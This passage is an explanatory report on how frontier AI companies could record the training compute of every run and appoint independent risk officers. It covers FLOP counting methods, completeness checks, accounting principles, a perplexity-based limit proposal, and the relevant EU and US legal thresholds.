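# Internal Compute Accounting and Risk Officers in Frontier AI Companies

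## What compute accounting and a risk officer are

Compute accounting means recording how much computation a company uses, for which job and for which AI model. A risk officer is an executive who assesses a company's risks independently of the people who build and sell its products. Banks have employed risk officers for decades. Researchers in AI governance now propose both measures for frontier AI companies, the few firms (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable general-purpose models. The proposal for compute accounting comes from work on chips, regulation and arms control, and the proposal for risk officers comes from work on corporate governance. Work on auditing covers both subjects. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists compute allocation and governance records among the confidential material that an outside auditor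 of such a company should see.

### Training runs and the unit of count

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, in a fixed arrangement. A training run is one continuous job, or a linked series of jobs, that changes those weights. Chips repeatedly pass data through the model, measure its error and adjust the weights slightly. Pre-training is the long initial run, in which the model learns general patterns from a huge body of text and other data. Post-training comes next and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs. Inference means running a model to produce outputs. It uses computation but does not change the weights, although developers also use it to generate data for later training.

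Many runs may therefore contribute to a single released model. The compute record is the company's log of chip use, with one entry per run. A model's development count is the total computation in all the runs that contributed to it.

Nearly all of this work is arithmetic on numbers in floating-point format, the computer's version of scientific notation, so the common unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A total in FLOP measures work done, and a rate in FLOP per second measures how fast a chip can do it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip with a peak rate of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that rate it would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Real jobs fall short of the peak because chips wait for data and for one another, and the share of the peak that a job achieves is called utilisation. The formula in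 *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) multiplies the peak rate by the utilisation, the seconds of active use and the number of chips. Ten thousand A100s at an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent would perform about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP in a week. They would need a little over thirteen weeks to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act begins to presume that a model poses systemic risk.

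Two people can honestly count the operations in the same training run and get different totals, because chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later. Model FLOP are the operations that the mathematics of training requires, and hardware FLOP are all the operations that the chips perform, including repeats. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that an operator reports as 10²⁵ FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

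### The case for counting computation

Governments and companies want an early sign of how capable, and so how dangerous, a model may be. Heim and Koessler argue that training computation is the best one available. Their argument starts from scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's prediction error falls predictably as training computation grows. Models with lower error tend to be more capable. A more capable model can help malicious users do more harm. It also leads more people to rely on it, so its failures can do more damage.

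A developer can estimate a training run's computation in advance from the model's size and the amount of data, but it can test the model's abilities only once the model exists. A company that knows beforehand that a run will be very large can tighten security before there are any weights to steal. Developers also have good financial reasons to make the estimate. Heim and Koessler, assuming a low rental price for chips, estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million in chip time in 2024, roughly ten times as much as a run of 10²⁵. Computation is also harder to game than a benchmark, at least for a fixed training method, because a developer that cuts computation gets a weaker model, whereas it can tune a model to do worse on a particular benchmark without weakening it much overall.

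Computation also leaves physical traces. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that frontier training needs large clusters of specialised chips, which outsiders can detect and count, and that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider chips more practical for an inspector to track than electricity, which has too many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up too little space. A cloud provider can also measure how long a customer's chips ran without seeing the customer's model or data.

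Computation measures risk only indirectly. It correlates with error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these links is exact. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and on others ability has appeared to jump suddenly while error fell smoothly. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, which a FLOP count doesn't measure. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with less computation each year. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that thresholds based on training computation could quickly become obsolete for reasons like these. Heim and Koessler accept that computation is "a very crude proxy for risk" and use it only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve closer testing. The test results then determine what safeguards a model needs.

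Post-training is a harder problem for their position. They report that post-training techniques can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. They still recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much computation. The highest figure they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14 per cent. These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and are a poor guide to models that rely on long reinforcement learning runs. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would instead count all the computation a developer spends on a project, except for work that only reduces risks to society. They add that nobody yet knows how growth in the computation used for inference will affect these measures.

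These objections apply more strongly to a legal threshold than to a company's own compute record. A threshold has to identify which models need scrutiny using one number. A record shows which runs took place, how large each was and which model each contributed to, and that information remains useful even if the link between compute and danger weakens.

### Who answers to whom

In most companies staff answer to managers, managers to the chief executive, and the chief executive to the board of directors. The board sets strategic priorities, oversees risk and can replace senior executives. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and that executives may tell directors what they want to hear. Boards therefore delegate detailed review to committees. A board risk committee is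 a group of directors who oversee risk and receive the risk officer's reports, while an audit committee usually receives internal audit's reports.

The three lines model is the standard description of how these duties divide. The first line is the people whose work involves taking risks, which in an AI company would be the researchers who launch training runs and the teams that release products. The second line, which includes the risk officer, advises those people, monitors them and challenges their judgement. The third line is internal audit, a unit inside the company but independent of management that tells the board whether the controls work. According to Schuett, the risk officer reports how much risk there is, and the head of internal audit reports how far the board can trust that account. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international professional body, maintains the model.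 Its *Statements of Position* now include a version dated July 8, 2026, written chiefly for boards. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the revision kept the core structure. For a compute record, the model implies that engineers write the entries, the risk officer's staff question them, and internal audit tests a sample against the chip logs.

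The model has critics, but according to Schuett most listed companies use it, and it is especially common in finance. AI developers were slower to adopt it. In a 2024 revision of his article, Schuett found no public sign that the leading developers had appointed a risk officer, formed a board risk committee or set up an internal audit function, though he noted that they might have done so under other names or without announcing it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) observes that assurance in the industry was still largely limited to narrow technical areas.

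### Correct entries and missing entries

External verification means that an outside party checks whether a company's statements are correct and complete. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that it is still needed when developers report on themselves. Publication alone would not be enough either. Brundage and colleagues point out that many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, so somebody has to examine them in private and publish a conclusion that others can rely on.

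Any such check has to establish whether the declared entries are correct and whether anything is missing. The distinction comes from nuclear inspection. In 1991, according to a chronology from the US Department of Energy (2021), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq. In 1995 the agency's board reaffirmed that its safeguards agreements should serve to verify both the correctness and the completeness of what states declare. An inspector can test correctness by examining what the declaration lists, but assurance that it is complete comes, according to the IAEA, from the ability to detect undeclared material and activities.

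Baker and colleagues adapted the agency's framework to AI in a working paper that has not yet been formally peer-reviewed. They write mainly about agreements between states, but the inspected party can also be a private company. To check correctness, the inspector confirms that each declared job ran as described and complied with the rules. To check completeness, the inspector looks for undeclared jobs on known chips and for chips that the company never declared. A company with something to hide would choose the route least likely to be detected, so the scheme is only about as strong as its weakest check.

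Accurate figures can mislead if they leave out relevant costs. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer put its direct development cost at under $6 million. They say the model learned in part from the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, whose training cost was not included in that figure. An auditor who checked every item in the $6 million would have missed this larger expense.

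For chip use, the main test of completeness is compute reconciliation, in which the inspector compares the total computation that a site performed with the sum of its declared uses. Suppose instruments at a data centre show that its chips performed 10²⁶ FLOP in a quarter, but the entries in the compute record add up to 7 × 10²⁵. The remaining 3 × 10²⁵ might be repeated operations that the company left out of its entries, inference that nobody logged, or an undeclared training run. If the totals match, a company can also use them to prove that it did not do something. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a developer that accounts for the full capacity of its data centres to show that it trained no model above a given size. That paper and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* both call this comparison "compute accounting", which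 could be confused with keeping the record itself.

Reconciliation covers only the sites the inspector knows about. A company that rents chips from several cloud providers could spread a run across them, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that providers would probably need to share information with one another.

The same two questions apply to a risk officer's reports, which may describe five incidents accurately and omit a sixth. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out materially significant deception by the company, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. So at present, an outsider with good access is better able to confirm what a company has declared than to rule out a deliberate omission.

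### How the two measures fit together

Most frontier companies have a safety framework, a published policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Suppose one such framework requires new tests for dangerous capabilities whenever a model's development count has grown by a set factor. The compute record shows when the model reached that point. The engineers in charge of the run can read the record, but they also want to finish on time. Schuett warns that when a safety commitment could force a costly pause, the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that their safeguards are adequate. A risk officer with no stake in the launch date can compare the record with the list of completed tests and report any overdue test to the chief executive or to the board risk committee, whose members can delay a release. Outside verifiers can then examine both the entry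 in the compute record and the officer's report to the board.

Without the record, the officer would have to rely on what the engineers chose to mention. But keeping a record doesn't require anyone to read it, and an outside verifier who sees it only once or twice a year may learn of the overdue test after the model is already on sale.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the two measures. Technical analysis can show what a company can count and how accurately. Laws and official guidance set out companies' obligations, while company documents describe what the companies say they do. Writing on organisational design explains how a reporting line should work. Studies of banks and of nuclear inspection come closest to measuring effects, though those settings differ from AI development in many ways. A few experiments have tested specific ways for outsiders to check computation, and case reports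 describe what happened when internal records or warnings were put under pressure.

No study appears to have measured the effect of compute accounting or a risk officer inside an AI company. Schuett's literature review found many empirical studies of internal audit in other industries, some of which associate it with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but apparently none that investigated its benefits and limits at frontier AI developers. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the tools for outside checking still need to be built or seriously stress-tested.

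## Technical analysis of how to record the compute of every run

A frontier company can build most of a compute record from data it already collects. Its job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, logs who submitted each job, how many chips it used and when it started and stopped. The finance department or a cloud provider bills each project for its chip-hours. The training program logs its speed, the model's error and the number of tokens (word fragments) it has processed. The hard part is joining these sources, because the scheduler's log does not distinguish pilots from final runs, and each training log covers only its own job.

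### What an entry contains

The table below gives one entry for an invented pre-training run, the example used throughout this section. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and the parent checkpoint is the one a run started from.

| Field | Entry for the invented run | Where the company would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | PT-014 | Job scheduler, with all restarts under one identifier |
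| Purpose | Pre-training of a new general-purpose model | Launch request |
| Parent checkpoint | None: new weights | Training configuration |
| Chips | 50,000, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | Job scheduler and hardware inventory |
| Start and end | 1 March to 4 April | Job scheduler, checked against billing |
| Utilisation | 40 per cent, counting model FLOP | Speed in the training log, divided by the peak rate |
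| Model FLOP | 6 × 10²⁵ | Model size and token count in the training log |
| Hardware FLOP | 8 × 10²⁵ | Counters on the chips, or model FLOP plus known repeats |
| Data sources | Web text, licensed books, one synthetic dataset | Data-loading configuration |
| Person responsible | Head of pre-training | Launch approval |

Some of these sources overlap, so the company can compare them to catch errors. Fifty thousand chips running for about 35 days use roughly 42 million chip-hours, and the bill should show about the same figure. Billing staff do not usually work for the training team, so an engineer who wanted to shrink an entry would also have to alter a financial record. A run of this size stops and restarts whenever chips fail, so the scheduler will list it as many jobs. Unless someone links those jobs into a single entry, the record will show dozens of modest runs instead of one very large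 one.

Software cannot reliably determine a run's purpose or who is responsible for it, but a company could collect both by refusing to allocate chips to any job submitted without them. The entry needs a human name even when an AI agent starts the run, and the name matters more as agents begin to launch jobs themselves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) recommends that companies list the actions that AI systems may take without human approval, such as starting a training run.

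The same paper offers the most direct judgement so far on whether companies could keep such a record. It proposes fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI systems have taken over AI research, including the distribution of a company's compute across pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and use by customers. Chan and colleagues rate this metric's feasibility as moderate to high. They think frontier companies probably already track compute meticulously, because these companies have to control costs and plan infrastructure, and because a pre-training run needs months of planning and reserved hardware. They infer this from how the business works and did not inspect any company's logs.

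Chan and colleagues expect the main difficulty to be sorting uses into categories. Suppose a researcher asks a model to write code, and the company later trains a new model on the transcripts. The job was internal inference when it ran but later became data generation, so nobody could have labelled it correctly at the time. They suggest one automatic classifier to tag jobs as engineers submit them to the cluster, and another to tag the logs of internal chats and agents. Some labels would still need correcting later, so a sound record would keep the original label beside the amended one. Companies also organise research differently, so two firms could apply the same categories in good faith and still produce figures that an outsider cannot compare.

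Confidentiality is another obstacle, because a breakdown of compute shows competitors how many chips a company has and how productively it uses them. Many frontier companies stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024, according to Chan and colleagues. Outsiders can estimate compute from spending, but not in enough detail to separate one use from another.

### Two ways to count the same run

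One method of counting works from the model and its data. For each token, every parameter (in practice, every weight) takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the model to decide how to adjust it. This costs 2 FLOP per parameter to trace the error back through the layers and another 2 to find the change that each weight needs. The total is 6:

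model FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The invented model has 4 × 10¹¹ active parameters and trains on 2.5 × 10¹³ tokens, so its pre-training takes 6 × 10²⁵ model FLOP. The formula should count only active parameters because many large models use only some of their weights for each token. The formula omits part of the attention calculation, in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. That part is usually small but grows with the length of the text, so a run on very long documents needs a fuller formula.

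The other method works from the machines, as in the earlier A100 example:

FLOP = chips × peak rate × utilisation × seconds

Fifty thousand chips, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, perform 2 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP per second at 40 per cent utilisation. At that rate, a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 3 million seconds, or about 35 days. On many chips the peak rate roughly doubles with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, so the entry should also state the number format.

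Because the two methods use different evidence, an auditor can check each against the other. If the training log records 2.5 × 10¹³ tokens but the scheduler shows that the chips were busy for 70 days, the auditor would want to know whether utilisation was half the stated figure or the chips did something else for half the time.

The methods can also give different results for an innocent reason, because hardware FLOP include recomputation. Full recomputation repeats the whole forward step (the first 2 of the 6 FLOP), adding 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The invented run then needs 8 × 10²⁵ hardware FLOP to do 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training mathematics. Its utilisation is 40 per cent if the company counts only model FLOP, but about 53 per cent if it counts everything the chips did. Someone who divided the hardware total by the 40 per cent speed would wrongly conclude that the run lasted 46 days.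 Recording both totals, and stating which one the utilisation figure refers to, prevents this mistake.

### From one run to one model

After pre-training the invented model, the company uses another 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning. In each round the model generates attempts at a task, which takes 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, and then trains on them, which takes another 6. If it trains on everything it generates, this is enough compute for about 9 trillion tokens. Generation tends to run at low utilisation, because a model produces tokens one after another and the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. Applying the 40 per cent utilisation figure from pre-training to the chip-hours used for generation would therefore overstate the compute.

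Another 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP go to synthetic data, which is text that an existing model writes to train the new one. Generating this text is inference, not training, but the record needs an entry for it because the text affects the new model. The last 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP go to pilots, which test settings at small scale, and to abandoned branches, which are runs that the developers continued from a checkpoint and then dropped.

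| Work | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, model FLOP only | 6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| Synthetic data | 0.5 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Pilots and abandoned branches | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level in a 2025 US export rule that the government has since rescinded, falls between the narrow count of 6 × 10²⁵ and the broad count of 1.2 × 10²⁶. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data bring the total close to the threshold, and the abandoned work takes it over. Counting the 2 × 10²⁵ repeated operations from pre-training instead of the abandoned work would also take it over. The company could therefore choose a definition that keeps this model below the threshold without changing how it develops the model.

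### What belongs in the count

Casper and colleagues wrote their seven accounting principles to limit that freedom. When they published in 2025, they knew of only two open sets of guidelines. One was a 2024 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. The other was the European Commission's 2025 draft guidance on the AI Act, which explains how the Commission interprets the law but is not itself law.

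Their leading principle is to count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including work that turned out to be unnecessary. They object to three practices they found in the earlier guidelines: counting only end-to-end training, leaving out recomputation and leaving out discarded branches. They think each would let a developer hide a large part of its work.

The argument for a narrower count is that regulators who want an early sign of what a model can do should count only the operations that shaped its weights. Recomputation adds nothing to the weights. If it is counted, two companies could train identical models on identical data, and the one whose chips had less memory would report a third more compute. A branch that the developers abandoned did not directly shape the final weights either, and counting it makes careful experimentation look dangerous. These points are fair if the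 count is used for prediction, but they are weaker if developers try to game it. A developer often learns from a failed branch which settings to use next, and if abandoned work doesn't count, it has a reason to label as much work as possible as abandoned.

The dispute over counting recomputation matters less if the record of a run includes both model FLOP and hardware FLOP, because it can then be used under either rule. An auditor can derive model FLOP from the model's size and token count, and hardware FLOP from chip usage. Discarded branches are harder to account for because the auditor has to judge whether they contributed anything to the final model. A saved list of parent checkpoints would settle the clearest cases.

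Compute accounting matters even more with distillation, in which a developer trains a model, the pupil, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The pupil can gain considerable ability from comparatively little training. Casper and colleagues read the Frontier Model Forum's brief as letting developers leave out the compute that trained the teacher, whereas the Commission's draft counts both teachers and data curation. They side with the Commission and warn that a standard that omits the teacher's compute may achieve little. One argument against including it is double counting. The teacher has its own development count, so if it later helps train ten pupils, its compute will be counted eleven times. This would greatly inflate an estimate of the industry's total, but it is not a problem when measuring how much compute contributed to one particular model.

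Their example was DeepSeek-V3's budget of about $6 million, which left out the cost of training its teacher model, R1. In a paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek put R1's own training at about $294,000 of chip time, roughly 5 per cent of the V3 budget, so the missing cost was much smaller than the example suggests. The $294,000 covers only the steps that turned V3's base model into R1, but the V3 budget already includes the base model, and adding it again would count it twice. A more important omission may be the cost of earlier research and of test runs on architectures, algorithms and data, which DeepSeek's 2024 technical report on V3 openly excluded without giving a figure. The distillation loophole is real, since another company's teacher model might cost far more than the model it trains, but the DeepSeek case is stronger evidence for counting the compute used in experiments.

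Casper and colleagues allow two exemptions. One, which the Frontier Model Forum also supports, covers the compute behind resources that were already free to everyone, such as an open dataset or a model with published weights. Records of how such resources were made are often poor, and every developer can start from them. However, a company could abuse this exemption by publishing its own half-finished model and then building on it without counting the compute used to train it. They suggest that regulators might still count the compute behind anything the developer itself released within, say, six months before the new project began.

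The other exemption covers work that only reduces risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material out of training data, teaching a model to refuse criminal requests or testing it for threats to national security. Counting this work toward a compute threshold would discourage developers from doing it. But safety work can overlap with product work. Fine-tuning that makes a model refuse dangerous requests may also make it follow ordinary instructions better, and a company near a threshold has a reason to describe product work as safety work. Casper and colleagues would require developers to justify each exemption in a form that an auditor can check. The safest practice is to log safety work like any other job and subtract it later, because a company that never logs it will be unable to explain the gap between its entries and the total for the whole site.

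Under the remaining principles, developers may use reasonable estimates when they lack exact data, for example when they buy outputs from another company's model and know the price but not the FLOP. They should produce an itemised report that gives, for each activity, its purpose, the calculation, the result and the reasons for any estimate or exemption. Laws should set separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a developer can either pay more for human-written data, which uses no compute, or save money with machine-generated data, which uses a lot. Regulators should also revise the standards often, perhaps every three or six months.

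The case for these rules is an argument about incentives. Its proponents presented it at a workshop and have not tested whether companies report more honestly under the rules. They accept that their scheme would add to the regulatory burden and that sharing such detail with regulators creates a security risk. The itemised report depends least on the rest of their case, because if a company logs every activity separately, a regulator can apply the broad rule, the narrow rule or a new one to the same entries.

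### Experiments, shared runs and continual training

That approach is harder to apply to experiments, because the link between a small run and a finished model is often indirect. A pilot that sets the learning rate for the next large run clearly belongs to that run, but a study of a new training technique might help every model the company builds for years. Casper and colleagues concede that some ambiguity here is inevitable and rely on the itemised report to expose it. A company could count the study's compute in full toward each model that uses the technique, or divide it among them. Counting it in full overstates the company's total, while dividing it makes a model's count depend on how many others the company builds. The company could also keep general research in a separate account, which regulators could watch for unusual growth. Whichever rule the company picks, it should state the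 rule in the record and use it for every model.

Shared runs are easier to account for. Suppose the company uses the invented pre-training run as the base for a chat model, a coding model and a small research model. Each contains everything the base learned, so each model's development count should include the full 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Splitting the figure three ways would give each model only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far less than went into it. An auditor can calculate a model's count by using the parent-checkpoint field to trace the model back to the first run, adding up the entries along the way. To find the company's total compute, the auditor adds up every entry once, regardless of how many models build on it.

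Three models this closely related may also behave so similarly that separate legal duties for each would be wasteful. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers could regulate the developer or a whole family of models instead, but leave the details to others.

Continual training, in which a company keeps updating a model after release, has no natural end date. Suppose the hypothetical model is released after 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, not counting abandoned work, and then receives weekly updates of 10²⁴ FLOP. Each update is small, but the total reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in the fifth week. A record that ended at release would miss the crossing. The company could instead open a new entry for every update it deploys, listing the parent checkpoint and a running total. It could also set a reporting date for runs that never deploy anything, so that a job left open for a year is recorded sooner.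 California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed a related problem by setting a second threshold for further development of a model the bill already covered.

### Effective compute

None of these counts reflects algorithmic improvements, which let a developer get the same ability from fewer operations. The usual correction is effective compute, the number of FLOP that a fixed reference method would need to match a given model. If the invented company's methods are three times as efficient as those of the reference year, its 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training equal 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, which puts the run above a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP instead of below it.

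The factor of three is the difficult part. One metric Chan and colleagues propose is the yearly fall in the FLOP needed, both in training and in use, to reach a fixed test score. A company can estimate this by comparing models it trained with different methods and amounts of compute. Existing runs would give a partial answer, but the company might have to train some models purely for the comparison.

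The result also depends on scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The factor quadrupled between two experiments that were both tiny by frontier standards, so a multiplier from small tests could be badly wrong for a run a billion times larger. Efficiency also doesn't measure the best score that anyone can reach. A company might halve the compute needed to get half the answers right without ever getting more than half right.

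Effective compute is therefore an estimate that depends on the reference method, the test and the scale. It is useful alongside the raw count, with those choices stated, but it is a poor replacement for the raw count, which an auditor can trace to chips and hours.

### The proposal to use perplexity

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring the result of training directly. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that companies should track their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and compare scores with one another. He also wants developers to agree on limits that combine perplexity with other measurements. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* quotes him asking for a standard that sets "a first limit on development" and states what developers must achieve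 before they pass it. One example, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, would be a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

Perplexity comes from the probability that a model gives to each token that actually comes next. Take the natural logarithm of each probability, average the results over the whole test text and reverse the sign:

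log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

Here n is the number of tokens. Log-perplexity is also the cross-entropy loss that training reduces, the "error" in the scaling laws. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, so a log-perplexity of 0.99 gives a perplexity of about 2.7, as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Pachocki reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. If those figures use natural logarithms, as is customary, the typical probability of the correct token (a geometric average) rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 40 per cent for GPT-4 and more than 45 per cent for recent models.

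The measure is appealing because it reflects better algorithms. A method that gets more from the same FLOP lowers the score, even though the recorded compute is unchanged. Pachocki thinks a model's other abilities come from prediction, and his evidence is mainly what OpenAI observed. He reports that a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and he expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. The association is suggestive, but many things improved at OpenAI over the same period. In the newsletter analysis *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the association does not establish that lower perplexity caused the jump in mathematics.

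METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the scores OpenAI published for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The scores alone cannot explain the change. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a pseudonymous forum user, suggests a similar, ordinary explanation, that two years of delayed research produced results just as OpenAI resumed scaling up its pre-training. Neither account includes the FLOP of each run. If OpenAI published those figures beside the scores, outsiders could begin to separate the effect of larger runs from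 the effect of better methods.

The proposal's most serious weakness is that it covers only pre-training. According to Pachocki's own list of drawbacks, reproduced in Mint's *Explained*, chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, greatly increases ability without lowering perplexity. thezvi notes that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they are almost three years apart and OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. A limit on perplexity would have captured almost none of that progress. It would also encourage a company close to the limit to use its next chips for reinforcement learning, a shift that would appear in the compute record but not in the perplexity score.

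Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because they depend on the test text and on how each model divides it into tokens. Suppose one model splits a file of 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens and averages a loss of 0.8, while another splits it into 200 longer tokens and averages 1.0. The second looks worse, but both have a total loss of 200 and predict the file equally well. Dividing the total loss by bytes instead of tokens gives both models the same score. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested this measure, known as bits per byte, when Microsoft published its own result. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, and thezvi quotes Suleyman as calling the figures directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that splits the text. Suleyman added that Microsoft's access to the test set was a special case.

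OpenAI's series may not be fully consistent either. thezvi reports a concern that the figures do not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and adds that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The test text comes from OpenAI's internal code. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki concedes that this is a poor guide to the general ability of older models.

A numerical limit also has to allow for a floor on loss. Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss cannot reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Scaling laws usually describe the loss above the floor as falling by a fixed proportion each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. If, as an invented example, this part of the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.1, cutting it from 0.10 to 0.09 takes a little under three times as much compute, while cutting it from 0.02 to 0.01 takes about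 a thousand times as much. An improvement of 0.01 can therefore be a routine upgrade or an enormous advance, depending on how close the loss is to a floor that regulators would have to guess. Pachocki similarly warns that near the floor, small gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

A company could add the score to its compute record with little extra work. It would run each large pre-trained model on a fixed test set and record the result, the tokenizer and the version of the test. The test text would have to stay out of the training data, or a model could score well by memorising it. An outside auditor could guard against this by keeping a separate test set secret and running it on the company's own systems, provided that the weights tested were those of the model in the entry.

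## What laws and official guidance require

The legal duties relevant to compute accounting and risk officers are counting computation, documenting it, and naming who is responsible for risk. Most laws use computation only to decide which models they cover. A company therefore needs a total for each model near a threshold, but none of the rules below requires it to keep an entry for every run or to appoint a risk officer. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

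| Rule | Status | Computation | Responsibility for risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | A total for each model, with notification at 10²⁵ FLOP | No named post |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 8 | Voluntary | No counting duty | Duties divided among board, executives and auditors; a risk officer is one way to comply |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports on training above 10²⁶ operations and on very large clusters | No named post |
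| California's SB 53 | In force | Whether a model's total exceeds 10²⁶ operations | "Internal governance practices" |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Largely as in California | Largely as in California |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Whether a model's total exceeds 10²⁶ operations | Internal governance practices, with an audit of the senior staff in charge |
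| California's November 2026 proposals | Recommendations | Disclosure of compute used to automate AI development | Licensed outside verifiers |

### The European threshold and how to count toward it

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose such a risk once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the European market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, but must still notify the Commission.

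The hypothetical model from the previous section would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on the sixth day of pre-training. Its developer would know this in advance from the training plan, so the two weeks would start before that day. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, support this reading. They also list pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among the activities whose compute counts toward the threshold.

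The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to make the estimate. The guidelines are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Providers may estimate from chip use or from the model's architecture, as described earlier. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, either estimate must be accurate to within 30 per cent.

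The permitted error matters only near the threshold. A provider that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. A frontier company training at 6 × 10²⁵ is far above it whichever method it uses. For that company, the choice of definition can matter more than the permitted error. In the invented run, counting hardware FLOP instead of model FLOP raises the total by a third.

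The guidelines treat a model that its original provider trains further as the same model, so the provider adds the new compute to the existing total. A different company that modifies the model may become a provider itself. The test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the company could use about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP before it took on a provider's duties.

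Often the modifying company will not know how much compute was used to train the original model, because many frontier developers no longer publish the figure. The guidelines then set the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a tenth of the allowance in the example, so more modifiers fall under the law when the original developer keeps its figure secret. Their documentation has to cover only the modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, but anyone who exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model must meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

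### Documents the Commission can ask for

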